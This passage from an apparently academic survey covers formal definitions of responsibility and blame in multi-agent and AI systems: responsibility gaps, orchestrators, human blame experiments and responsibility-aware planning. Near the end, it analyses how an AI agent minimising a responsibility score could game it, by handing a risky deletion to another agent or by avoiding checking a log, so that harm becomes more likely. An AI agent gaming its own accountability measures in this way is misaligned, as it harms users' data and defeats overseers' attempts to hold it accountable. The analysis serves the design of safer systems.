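Agents often do not know everything that has happened. In 2017, two candidates for a council seat in Northumberland, England, tied and drew straws. Suppose one candidate holds a long straw and a short one, and her rival picks. If he loses, the basic definition makes him responsible because he could have picked the winning straw, even though he could not have known which one it was. Naumov and Tao therefore add the usual requirement that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome.

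This breaks the exact match between gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships. There is still no gap if every course of events includes an agent that knows how to bring about either outcome, but some procedures avoid a gap without such an agent. They still need an agent that knows how to bring about one outcome and has a strategy for bringing about the other, though it may not know which strategy that is. Having such an agent does not guarantee that somebody is responsible. For example, if the rival can also concede, he knows how to lose, and one of the straws would make him win. But if he loses, nobody is responsible, because nobody knew how to make him win.

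### Putting the agents in order

A designer may require only that someone be responsible for every harmful result, even if nobody is responsible for good ones. Jiang and Naumov (2025) study this weaker requirement in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. In one of their examples, fish die only if two factories both pollute a river. If the fish die, either factory could have saved them, so there is no gap, but there is diffusion because both are responsible. Neither factory is a dictator, because neither can guarantee that the fish die.

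Making agents act one after another can remove a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team that must send a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each have a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose without consulting one another and neither man matches Ann, the team is disqualified and nobody is responsible.

| Order of choosing | Responsible if the team is disqualified |
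|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles, since either could have matched Ann |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann, since she could have matched either man |

Having agents act in sequence does not always help. In the clemency procedure, either the board or the governor moves first and can refuse, and then nobody could have guaranteed clemency. Acting in sequence also cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, because an agent that could guarantee safety without seeing the others' moves can still do so after seeing some of them.

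Shi found a method that checks a procedure for these problems in time polynomial in the size of its tree. But a tree for 30 agents with two options each has more than a billion endpoints. Jiang and Naumov instead describe a procedure by a fixed order in which each agent acts once and a logical formula that states which combinations of actions are acceptable. The procedure has no gap if for every harmful combination there is an agent with an alternative action that prevents harm for every response by later agents. This pattern of "for every, there is, for every" defines the class of problems called Π₃. Ruling out diffusion needs only "for every, there is", which defines Π₂. Jiang and Naumov prove that the two checks are complete for these classes, meaning that each is as hard as any problem in its class.

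Checking that exactly one agent is responsible for each harm is only Π₂-complete. The first agent able to guarantee safety must settle the result with its own move, so the check does not have to cover every later response. Otherwise, a later agent could share responsibility for some harm. If harm is still possible when the first such agent moves, that agent can guarantee harm as well as safety, which makes it a dictator. A designer who cares only about harm can therefore avoid gaps without a dictator, but cannot avoid both gaps and diffusion without one.

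Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers cannot rely on brute force or on guessing a good procedure and then verifying it. This is fair for large teams but too strong for small ones. Five agents with four options each have 1,024 combinations of actions, which a program can check almost instantly. For large teams, it is safer to build in a feature that rules out responsibility gaps, such as a final agent that can always block a harmful result.

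A designer can also change who controls which decision. In Mohsen and Naumov's example of three factories choosing between lakes in turn, the gap disappears if one company controls the second and third factories, because that company can always save the fish. They also see having several responsible agents as a safeguard, which they call "peer oversight". In a larger version, six factories each dump one load, and four loads kill the fish in a lake. One AI agent could control the first three factories and another the last three. Either agent can save all the fish by sending its three loads to three different lakes, so both are responsible for any deaths.

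Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control makes at least k agents responsible for every harm, then a division among just k agents does so too. Their algorithm finds such a division in time polynomial in the size of the decision graph. With two responsible agents, a single rogue agent cannot cause harm as long as the other acts to prevent it. The protection is weaker if both agents run the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

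### Responsibility for the gap itself

If a conference chair assigns nobody to review a paper, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) develops this idea, which Shi introduced. An agent has second-order responsibility for a harm if nobody is responsible for it in the ordinary, first-order sense and the agent could have guaranteed that this gap would not arise. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for a gap at the second order, and so on. When a clemency board refuses a petition, it has second-order responsibility, because if it had approved the petition, only the governor could have been to blame for a refusal.

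Suppose factories A, B and C decide in that order whether to dump 20 kg of pollutant into a river, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish.

| First factory to dump | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| C | C, at the first order |
| B | B, at the second order |
| A | A, at the third order |

Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once in turn, somebody is always responsible at order n or lower, provided that some combination of actions would have avoided the harm. If everyone before the last agent follows one such combination, the last agent can avoid the harm by completing it, and so is responsible at the first order if harm occurs. The second-to-last agent can therefore ensure, by following the combination, that someone will be responsible at the first order for any harm. Repeating this argument back to the first agent takes at most n steps.

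This formally closes every gap, but the order of an agent's responsibility is a poor guide to how serious its part was. Factory A dumped enough to kill the fish by itself, yet its responsibility is more remote than C's would have been for the same act. Jiang and Naumov also argue that higher orders avoid diffusion, which is true in the factory example but not in the open vote on the cat. If Ann and Bob both vote to kill the cat, either could have prevented the gap by voting to spare the cat, so both have second-order responsibility.

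The theorem does not cover the paper ballot. No voter there can guarantee that the cat survives or that anyone will be responsible if it dies, so going to a higher order never closes the gap. Checking for gaps also gets harder as the order rises. Jiang and Naumov prove that ruling out a gap up to order d is complete for the class Π₂d₊₁, which adds two alternations of "there is" and "for every" with each order.

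### Groups and shares

One can instead hold a group responsible, usually the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Any two of the three voters could together have saved the cat, so the paper ballot no longer leaves a responsibility gap. But this does not settle which voter should answer for the death, and Jiang and Naumov object that it recreates the circle of blame.

Some definitions assign each voter a numerical share or degree of responsibility. If all three vote to kill the cat, each has a Shapley share of 1/3 and a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in Chockler and Halpern's sense. If Charles votes to spare it and loses, Baier and colleagues' strategic version of the Shapley share still gives him 1/3, because he could have saved the cat together with either Ann or Bob. Their causal version gives Ann and Bob 1/2 each and Charles nothing, which seems fairer.

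If the agents together could have avoided the harm, at least one of them always has a positive causal share. A responsibility gap can still arise when someone has to act on those shares. For example, a company that ignored shares of 10% or less would hold nobody responsible in a group of ten or more agents with equal shares.

### The dispute over responsibility voids

Philosophers call these gaps "responsibility voids" and disagree about whether they exist. Dennis Thompson argued in 1980 that responsibility is often very hard to assign when many people contribute to an outcome, which he called the problem of many hands. Philip Pettit later described a problem of "no hands", in which a group is responsible for something but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees reply that such conclusions are "too quick".

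Much of the argument concerns committees that vote separately on several criteria. Suppose Ann thinks a job candidate fails on experience, Bob on references and Charles on languages, and each thinks the candidate meets the other two criteria. The candidate passes every criterion by two votes to one, so the committee hires someone whom each member would have rejected. Christian List analysed this "discursive dilemma" in 2006 and is among the philosophers who hold that a group can be responsible when no member is.

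Yet each member could have stopped the hire by lying. If Ann had also failed the candidate on references, the candidate would have lost that criterion two to one. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte explain that denying a void here relies on an assumption about untruthful votes. They also prove that voids cannot arise under a monotonic rule, where an extra yes never turns acceptance into rejection. Their test is whether a member did their best to prevent the outcome, not whether the member could have guaranteed a different one. In the cat vote, a vote to spare the cat can only help it, so everyone who votes to kill it is responsible.

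On the hiring committee, the surest way to oppose the candidate is to vote no on everything. None of the three did that, so all are responsible for a hire they honestly opposed. One could avoid this by ruling out lying as an alternative, much as Braham and van Hees rule out alternatives that demand too much of an agent, but then the responsibility void returns. The best-effort test is also hard to extend beyond a single simultaneous vote. Mohsen and Naumov find it unclear what an agent's best effort would be when agents move in turn.

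Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reach a result close to Naumov and Tao's in a different way. They show that, in a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can avoid voids only if it allows "fragmentation", where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, one member might be responsible for hiring somebody inexperienced and another for hiring somebody with poor references.

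### Orchestrators

Many teams of AI agents have an orchestrator, which divides a task among other agents and decides what to do with their results. If it can overrule them, it is in the dean's position and is responsible even for what it delegates. In the clinic, an orchestrator that could withhold the dose guide would be responsible for the overdose no matter which agent had made the mistake. There would be no responsibility gap, but the orchestrator would be responsible after every failure, which would not help the clinic decide which agent to repair.

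An orchestrator that can only give instructions is not a dictator, because the other agents may not follow them. Even obedient language-model agents choose their output partly at random, so an orchestrator can seldom guarantee a good result. But by stopping the run, it can often guarantee that nothing happens. That is enough to make it responsible for harm caused by an action, such as the overdose, but not for harm caused by a failure to act, as when a warning never reaches a doctor.

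Limited knowledge can bring the gap back. Suppose that withholding a sound guide also counts as a harm, because patients need it. An orchestrator that sees only summaries cannot tell a sound guide from a faulty one, so it knows of no strategy that avoids harm and is not responsible for either mistake.

Even where the theorems show that some agent is responsible, that agent may be a program. Naumov and Tao note that "responsibility gap" can also mean a case where the agent that would normally be responsible lacks moral agency. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. But if a developer, a deployer and a user each controlled part of the system, and none of them could have guaranteed that it would do no harm, there may be no single responsible person either.

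## Whether the definitions match human judgements

Most arguments for and against these definitions rely on what seems right about an example. Beckers, for instance, finds it unacceptable to conclude that nobody in a firing squad is responsible for the death. Psychologists have asked larger numbers of people to rate the agents in a story or game, and compared the ratings with formal scores.

### Team games

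In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) recruited 40 people online to judge contestants in a game show. Each contestant had to click a certain number of times on a dot that moved after every click. Teams had two or four players. In some games one player's success was enough for the team to win, in others everyone had to succeed, and the rest mixed the two rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was for the team's result. They then saw who had succeeded and rated how responsible A was for the win or loss.

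Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility correlated at 0.77 with the responsibility ratings. It matched the ratings best when the game stayed the same and only the results changed. In one game that the team could not win without A, A's average rating was 48 out of 100 when its degree was 1/3 and 58 when it was 1/2. In two cases where the degree was 1, the averages were 82 and 90. The but-for test would have assigned A no responsibility in the first two cases, so people seem to hold an agent partly responsible when it came close to making a difference.

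The score did badly when the rules of the game changed. Suppose all four players fail and the team loses:

| Rule for winning | How critical A was beforehand | A's degree of responsibility | A's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| All four must succeed | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Participants held A more responsible when all four had to succeed, the opposite of what the degrees predict. The Shapley value gives A the same share in both games. Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people also consider criticality, which is how important an agent looked before anyone acted. Their simplest measure is 1 for a player the team cannot win without, and 1/m for each of m players when any one of them is enough to win. This measure correlated at 0.97 with the participants' ratings of how critical A was.

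They use "pivotality" for how close an agent came to making the difference, and measure it by the degree of responsibility. Their formula combines the two:

responsibility = a + w × criticality + (1 − w) × pivotality

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, and the constant a raises or lowers all the ratings. The correlation rises to 0.90, and the typical error falls from 19.6 points to 10.8. Most of the improvement comes from criticality. If the plain but-for test replaces the degree of responsibility in the formula, the correlation is still 0.89, because the two measures almost always agreed in these games. The rise from 48 to 58 is better evidence for a graded score.

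Including criticality could reverse which approval rule makes the two agents that reviewed a faulty software change more responsible. If one approval is enough for release, both reviewers must reject the change to stop it, so each has a criticality of 1 and a pivotality of 1/2. If release needs both approvals, either reviewer can stop it, so each has a criticality of 1/2 and a pivotality of 1. If w, the weight on criticality, is above 1/2, which would fit the ratings of the four-player losses, a reviewer is more responsible when one approval is enough. The degree of responsibility and the Shapley share are both higher when release needs both approvals. However, reviewers who choose to approve a change may differ from players who fail a test of skill.

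An earlier experiment that Lagnado and colleagues review tested whether people divide a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who failed. A team needed successes from C, from D, and from either A or B. In two of the cases, A and two other players failed, but participants blamed A less when B succeeded than when C did. The degree of responsibility predicts this drop, falling from 1/2 to 1/4, and so does the Shapley value, which falls from 1/6 to 0 because A's success would have added nothing to B's. An equal split would give A the same blame in both cases.

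### Skill, effort and knowledge

People also blame someone more for performing worse, even when the difference doesn't affect the result. In another of the earlier games, players estimated the number of triangles in a figure, and under one rule the team lost if anyone was off by more than two. A player who was off by four was blamed more for a loss than one who was off by three, although either error was enough for the team to lose.

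*Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes a similar result for teams of three athletes who performed in turn. Each could score up to 10 points, and the team needed 15. If the first two scored less than 5 between them, the team was certain to lose. Participants still blamed the third athlete more for a low score than for a high one. They reduced the blame when the loss was already certain, but only if they had been told that athletes knew their teammates' scores, so the athlete's knowledge mattered more than their own.

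The evidence supports judging agents by their epistemic states, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness fits only part of it. An athlete who knows that the team has already lost scores 0 under their formula, however badly he performs. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also imagine slightly different situations in which his performance would have mattered. A poor performance may also mean either that he lacks skill or that he stopped trying.

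Ability had a clearer effect in a study of 21 people. In the study, a goalkeeper dived the wrong way for two penalties. He could have saved one by diving the right way, but the other was too close to the post for him to reach. Fourteen people blamed him more for the shot he could have saved, seven blamed him equally for both, and nobody blamed him more for the shot he couldn't reach. These judgements agree with the but-for test and with Mu and Najib's view that responsibility increases with capability. The study does not show how people would judge a goalkeeper who had neglected his training, which would be closer to the example of the car with bad brakes.

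*The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* found that people more often held agents responsible for consequences the agents did not know about if the agents could have found out. Participants also held agents responsible for not wanting to learn about a risk. A formula that uses only the agent's actual beliefs would miss this, so the results favour using the beliefs the agent should have had, or judging its earlier decision not to look.

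### Typical and atypical actions

An action can seem more or less of a cause depending on how normal it was. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) tested this with four stories about Suzy and Billy. In one, both enter a room and a motion detector goes off. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but in some versions Billy is not. The detector responds to one person in some versions and needs two in others. The 426 people in the analysis rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

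| What the outcome required | Billy followed the rules | Billy broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Either action | 4.18 | 3.25 |

Breaking a rule made Billy seem more of a cause when the outcome needed both actions, but less of a cause when either action was enough. A second experiment, with 370 people, found the same pattern for events that were unlikely but not forbidden.

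Icard and colleagues explain the reversal by what people imagine. The more normal an action is, the more often people imagine it happening and ask whether it would have been enough for the outcome. The less normal it is, the more often they imagine it not happening and ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur. Let p be the probability of Billy's action and q the probability of Suzy's. When either action is enough, Billy's is sufficient but not necessary, and his causal strength is p. When both are needed, his action is necessary but sufficient only if Suzy also acts, so his strength is

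(1 − p) × 1 + p × q

which increases as p falls. A rare action is thus a stronger cause in one case and a weaker cause in the other.

Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, also considered what the agents knew. Tom and Ben park in the two central spaces of a market place on a Friday, and a delivery truck cannot unload. Tom has parked there all week. Ben has either done the same or parked there only on Friday. In one version, the truck needs one space, so it is blocked only if both cars are there. In the other, the truck needs both spaces, so either car is enough to block it.

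The analysis covered 453 people, who rated each driver's causal role from 0 to 10. When both cars were needed and the drivers knew about the truck, Ben, whose parking was a one-off, was rated 6.07 and Tom, the regular, 4.86. Their ratings did not differ reliably when the drivers did not know about the truck. When either car was enough, Tom was rated higher, at 6.66 to Ben's 6.16. In *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states*, Kirfel and Lagnado (2021) argue from four further experiments that knowledge explains why the atypical agent gets the higher rating when both actions are needed. The regular's behaviour is easy to predict, so the atypical agent can better foresee the outcome.

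Beckers claims that his degree of responsibility predicts both patterns. Suppose that Tom parks in the centre on 90% of days and Ben on 10%, that each knows the other's habits, and that both know the truck is coming. If it takes both cars to block the truck, Ben's parking raises the chance of a blockage from 0 to 0.9, while Tom's raises it only to 0.1. If either car is enough, Tom's parking raises the chance from 0.1 to 1 and Ben's raises it from 0.9 to 1. Beckers's degree adds a term, weighted by α, for causing the outcome, but the other belief-based scores reverse as well:

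| Score | Both cars needed: Tom, Ben | Either car enough: Tom, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Degree of blame | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.55 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Degree with the α term | 0.1 + 0.1α, 0.9 + 0.9α | 0.9 + α, 0.1 + α |

The reversal is therefore evidence for including beliefs, but it does not favour Beckers's definition over Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's or over Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame.

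Other results fit all three belief-based scores less well. In the motion-detector story, Suzy does what she is supposed to do in every version. Billy has no obvious reason to change his expectations of her when he breaks a rule himself, so his scores should stay the same, yet his ratings changed by up to two points. In the parking experiment, Tom was rated higher when either car was enough, whether or not the drivers knew about the truck, and if anything the effect was weaker when they knew. Drivers who had never heard of the truck would expect no harm, so they would score 0.

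Kirfel and Lagnado ran a second experiment, with 735 people, in which the truck arrived unpredictably, either once every nine days or once every four weeks. The effect of typicality disappeared. The belief-based scores and the gap between Tom and Ben would shrink in proportion, but participants' ratings stayed near the middle of the scale.

These experiments asked how far someone *caused* an outcome and did not ask about blame, which may explain part of the mismatch. This explanation does not apply to the degree of responsibility, which is a causal score. This score is lower when either car alone is enough to cause the outcome, but participants in the first experiment gave higher average ratings in that case (6.52) than when both cars were needed (5.27).

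### Blame between people and AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied how people judge a user and an AI system that harm others together. In the study's story, the AI makes money by hacking bank accounts. About 160 people read one of three versions and rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

| Who made the decisions | User's blame | AI's blame |
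|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants assigned most of the blame to whoever chose the illegal means, and whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. In the first version, they thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without the AI, but they blamed the user 39 points more. Neither the but-for test nor the degree of responsibility can explain that gap. The blame ratings for the user and the AI add up to more than 100 in every version, so participants given separate scales did not treat blame as a fixed total.

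Three further experiments changed who was involved. When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even for the same action. When the story included the AI's developer, they judged the developer to be a major cause and the user to be less of a cause than before, but their judgement of the AI stayed about the same. When the story split the AI into a language model and an agentic tool, they judged the tool to be more of a cause than the language model. The result of the role swap is hard to explain with any of the formal definitions, because none of them distinguishes a person from a program with the same options and beliefs. Participants may have assumed that the AI had less control over what it did.

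*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 199 American mock jurors divided fault among a victim, the company that deployed an AI system, its user and the AI itself. Each juror judged two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, and 36% of the jurors gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Their degrees of responsibility would not have changed, because neither had done anything more, but when people have to divide a total, they must give a removed party's share to the others.

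Language models that judge a failure may not assign blame as people do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models with people on health-care decisions about patients whose behaviour might have contributed to their illness. Reasoning models' responsibility ratings were close to human ones, while other models' were notably lower. Both kinds of model were much less willing than people to say a patient was at fault, a difference that testing responsibility alone would have missed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses separate tasks for responsibility and blame. It also labels the judgements that lead to them, so researchers can check whether a model that reaches the same verdict as people does so for the same reasons.

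### Describing judgements or correcting them

A mismatch with human judgements refutes a definition meant to describe how people assign blame, but if the definition is meant to improve those judgements, the people could be the ones who are wrong. Lagnado and colleagues take a position in between, saying that the structural approach aims to match "reflective (considered) judgments". On that view, someone's first answer on a rating slider counts for less than the answer they would give after thinking about it.

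One human judgement that is probably mistaken comes from an experiment that Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and both win $1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. When asked who would blame whom more, 92% of participants said that Jones would blame Cooper more. Yet each toss was a but-for cause of the loss, and neither man could control how his coin landed. A definition that treats the two men equally therefore seems better than the participants' judgement.

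People's use of criticality in their ratings is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because a player whose team cannot win without her has a good reason to take extra care, and people can give that reason when someone challenges their ratings. But adding criticality would not correct every error in the formal scores. In Halpern's hospital example, the doctor who forgot his patient has a criticality of only 1/100, the same as each of the other ninety-nine doctors.

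Researchers who propose formal definitions cannot dismiss people's judgements whenever they are inconvenient, because they use judgements about examples to choose between definitions. Halpern and Pearl, for example, changed their definition after the gun-loading story. If a philosopher's verdict on one story is evidence, the ratings of several hundred people should be evidence too, unless there is reason to think they misunderstood the case. Glymour and colleagues, whose criticism Lagnado and colleagues partly accept, add that these verdicts cover only a very small part of the possible causal structures.

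Friedenberg and Halpern want their definition both to describe people's judgements of blame and to correct them. These aims conflict in the four-player games. If the players could have coordinated at no cost and each expected the others to fail, the definition gives everyone a share of 1/4 under either rule. Participants thought the difference between the rules was important, so the equal shares don't fully describe their judgements. Using the equal shares to correct those judgements requires an argument that being indispensable should not increase a player's share of the blame. Fitting the definition more closely to people's ratings would describe their judgements better, but it could also copy their biases. For example, a score fitted to Carro and Lagnado's role-swap experiment would make a person more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing.

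## Whether agents could use a definition when choosing

The participants in those experiments judged agents after the outcome, but an agent could also use a definition beforehand to choose what to do. Beckers wants his definition to serve both purposes, and suggests designing AI systems to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. A designer could do this by ruling out whole plans, by adding a penalty that the agent weighs against its reward, or by blocking single actions just before the agent takes them.

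### Ruling out plans

An agent that is still planning does not know what the others will do, so it can work out whether it might be responsible for a harm but not whether it will be. In Parker and colleagues' planning model, an agent "anticipates" responsibility under a plan if it would be responsible in at least one starting situation it considers possible, given at least one combination of plans by the others.

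Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has a plan under which it does not anticipate knowingly guaranteeing the harm. Nobody is responsible for an inevitable harm, and if the harm is avoidable, some joint plan avoids it, so the agent's own part of that plan cannot guarantee the harm. They think this result could help engineers build provably safe planning agents. But a plan can make a harm almost certain without guaranteeing it. Each of the three men who pushed a car off a cliff, when two would have been enough, would pass this test.

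Avoiding passive responsibility is more demanding, because an agent must never let a harm happen that it could have prevented. Suppose two agents stand next to different tables and both tables must be lifted. Neither agent can guarantee this alone. But an agent that does nothing will be passively responsible for the failure if the other lifts its table, so each can rule out responsibility only by lifting its own. If both agents reason this way, both tables go up, even if the agents cannot communicate. Parker and colleagues prove more generally that if every agent follows a plan that rules out passive responsibility for missing a goal, the group reaches the goal whenever it is reachable.

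Often no such plan exists. Suppose two cars have two time steps to cross a junction and will collide if they enter together. Either choice, going first or waiting, is a mistake if the other car does the same. Neither car can rule out responsibility, so the theorem does not help them decide who goes first.

In *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025) find that this problem is common and propose a weaker standard. An agent has "strong" passive responsibility for an outcome only if some alternative strategy would have prevented it and done at least as well in all other circumstances. An agent can always avoid strong responsibility by using a best-effort strategy, which is one for which no alternative does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some.

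In their example, an agent wants a plant to be watered exactly once, and it may also rain. If the agent never waters the plant and the weather stays dry, watering it in the morning would have been better. But the agent has an excuse, because if it had rained once, watering would have been a mistake. An agent that waters the plant day and night has no excuse, because the plant then always gets watered more than once. The standard ignores probabilities, so never watering would be excusable even in a desert, as long as rain was possible. The excuse also depends on which strategies are available. The agent would lose it if it could wait to see whether it rained and then water a dry plant, because that would be at least as good as never watering in any weather and better in a drought.

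These checks can take a lot of computation. Parker and colleagues treat a plan as a fixed list of actions, and deciding whether a plan might leave the agent passively responsible is NP-complete. De Giacomo and colleagues allow strategies that react to events. Checking one for strong passive responsibility can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas describing the outcome and the environment, but only polynomially with the size of the strategy, so the check is most practical when the formulas are short. Their model has one agent facing an environment, and they leave teams for later work.

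### Several goals at once

A car that only has to avoid responsibility for collisions can wait at the junction forever. It would then be actively responsible for never getting across, so a useful agent has to consider several goals together.

An agent could list, for each plan, every violation for which it could be responsible, and choose the plan with the least serious list. Parker (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, argues that this method can favour a plan that is worse whatever the other agents do. In his example, one plan violates exactly one of three values, and the other agents' actions determine which. A second plan always violates the two most important values. The agent chooses the second plan because its list contains two violations and the first plan's list contains three. The example works only if the agent has other plans that could have avoided each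 violation and gets no credit for values it upholds, although Parker's own definition does give such credit.

Parker instead proposes minimising regret, the gap between what happened and what the agent could have achieved given what the others did. For each pairing of agents, he tested this in 100,000 random one-move games with four actions and four values. An optimist chose the action with the best possible result. The table shows the first agent's average score in each pairing, or the agents' average score when one planner chose for both.

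| Pairing | Same priorities | Conflicting priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Two optimists | 33.2 | 19.0 |
| Two regret minimisers | 21.9 | 20.3 |
| Optimist with a random partner | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Regret minimiser with a random partner | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| One planner choosing for both | 48.5 | 44.4 |

Minimising regret helped most when the partner was unpredictable. When both agents had the same goals, it made them too cautious. A shared planner did far better in every case.

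Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, add that an agent should be responsible for several failures together only if one alternative would have avoided all of them. Suppose a cleaning robot had time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both, and did neither. Without this condition, it would be as responsible as a robot that did neither but had time for both. They also let an agent excuse its choice if the alternative could have turned out worse. They prove that a strategy minimises responsibility both with and without excuses exactly when it minimises regret and no other strategy dominates it. Both criteria are standard in decision theory, so an agent that already used them together would choose the same strategies without any concept of responsibility.

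### A penalty in the objective

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib let agents trade responsibility against reward. Each agent maximises

expected payoff − λ × degree of responsibility

where the degree is its Shapley share for the harm and λ is how heavily responsibility counts. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The method first finds the strategies that satisfy a required property, such as reaching a goal within a time limit. It then solves equations stating that an agent that randomises gets the same utility from every action it sometimes takes. Mu and Najib prove that this is possible in PSPACE, meaning that the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow exponentially.

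Their example is the icy junction, where car 2 has the worse brakes. Car 1 gets 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, car 2 gets 1 for braking and 3 for not braking, and a crash costs them 3 and 1. Their definitions then give these values:

| Cars that brake | Probability of a crash | Car 1's payoff and degree | Car 2's payoff and degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.12 | 2.64 and 0 | 0.88 and 0 |
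| Car 1 only | 0.2 | 2.4 and 0 | 2.8 and 0.08 |
| Car 2 only | 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.48 | 0.4 and 0 |
| Neither | 1 | −1 and 0.64 | 2 and 0.24 |

Car 1 does better by braking, whatever λ is. If car 1 brakes, car 2 gains 1.92 by not braking and adds only 0.08 to its degree, so car 2 brakes only if λ is above 24. Its braking lowers the probability of a crash from 0.2 to 0.12. A smaller penalty doesn't change either car's choice, because car 2's poor brakes keep its degree low.

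Mu and Najib publish a different solution. With λ = 10, car 1 brakes 42% of the time and car 2 brakes 62.5% of the time, which would make the probability of a crash 0.5. But its formulas give both cars a degree of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts the paper's definition. They also have the odd consequence that raising λ to 20 makes car 1 brake only 25% of the time and makes a crash more likely, because each car randomises to leave the other indifferent.

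In their earlier paper *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu, Najib and Oren (2025) consider two agents who must catch a ball without colliding. One catches and the other skips if they care only about responsibility, whereas the published solution for agents who care only about reward has both randomising. However, the first agent gets more for catching and the second gets more for skipping, so ordinary self-interest should lead to the same division of labour. The published solution differs because it counts rewards only in runs that end in a collision or a dropped ball. The example therefore does not establish that caring about responsibility improves coordination. Mu and colleagues also note that there may be no equilibrium with the required property, in which case a designer would have to add norms or change the rewards.

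### Blocking single actions

A car that follows the RSS rules only has to check its current distances, not predict whether it will be responsible for anything. A software agent could filter each action in a similar way, which would need much less computation than checking a plan against everything the other agents might do.

The filter needs a safe fallback for when it blocks an action. A car can brake and a program can hold back an email, but an agent that has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another may have no safe place to stop. A filter can also miss harm that builds up over several actions that each pass the check. It does not help the agent choose between permitted actions, so it would have to work alongside a planner or a reward.

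### How a lower score can mean more harm

Once an agent tries to minimise its score, flaws in the definition affect what it does. Suppose an agent has to delete one of two folders because a disk is full. One folder is still in use, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either. The agent can guess, check a log that shows which folder is safe to delete, at a cost of 1, or hand the job to a second agent. The second agent could check the log at the same cost, but it would guess instead, and one time in five it would delete both folders.

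| First agent's choice | Probability of losing the folder in use | Its Shapley share | Its blameworthiness, ignoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look in the log | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hand the job over | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Handing the job over makes the loss more likely but reduces the first agent's Shapley share, because the two agents split the responsibility. Suppose each agent's penalty is three times its share. The first agent gets −1 for looking, −1.5 for guessing and −0.9 for handing the job over, so it hands the job over. The second agent gets −0.9 for guessing and −1 for looking, so it guesses. Neither can do better by changing only its own choice, and there is a 60% chance of losing the folder. If the first agent couldn't delegate, the same penalty would make it look in the log.

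An agent that minimised its blameworthiness would not delegate the job to the second agent if it knew how that agent worked. But if it believed that the second agent always looked in the log, its blameworthiness for delegating would be 0, and it would have no reason to check this belief. An agent can also benefit from ignorance if the scoring starts too late. If the only choice scored is which folder to delete, a guess has a blameworthiness of 0, because the other folder was just as likely to be in use. The agent also has no strategic responsibility, since it did not know which choice would prevent the loss. Including the decision not to look in the log corrects both results. Another remedy is to use Hu and colleagues' standard, which is based on what a reasonably informed actor should have foreseen.

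Other definitions reward different behaviour. Under Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, an agent about to cause a harm could cut its score from 1 to 1/2 by getting a second agent to do something that would also be enough to cause the harm. Braham and van Hees's condition can favour an action that makes the harm more likely, as with the assassin at switch 2. Beckers's definition avoids this problem because it puts preventing the harm first. If the first agent followed this definition, it would also not hand over the folders, provided its beliefs about the second agent were accurate.

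A rule can have a similar loophole. If whoever deletes a folder must look in the log first, the first agent complies by deleting nothing. The folder is still safe if the second agent has to follow the rule too. But if the second agent belongs to another company with no such rule, the folder can be lost without anyone breaking a rule.

### When agents delegate to one another

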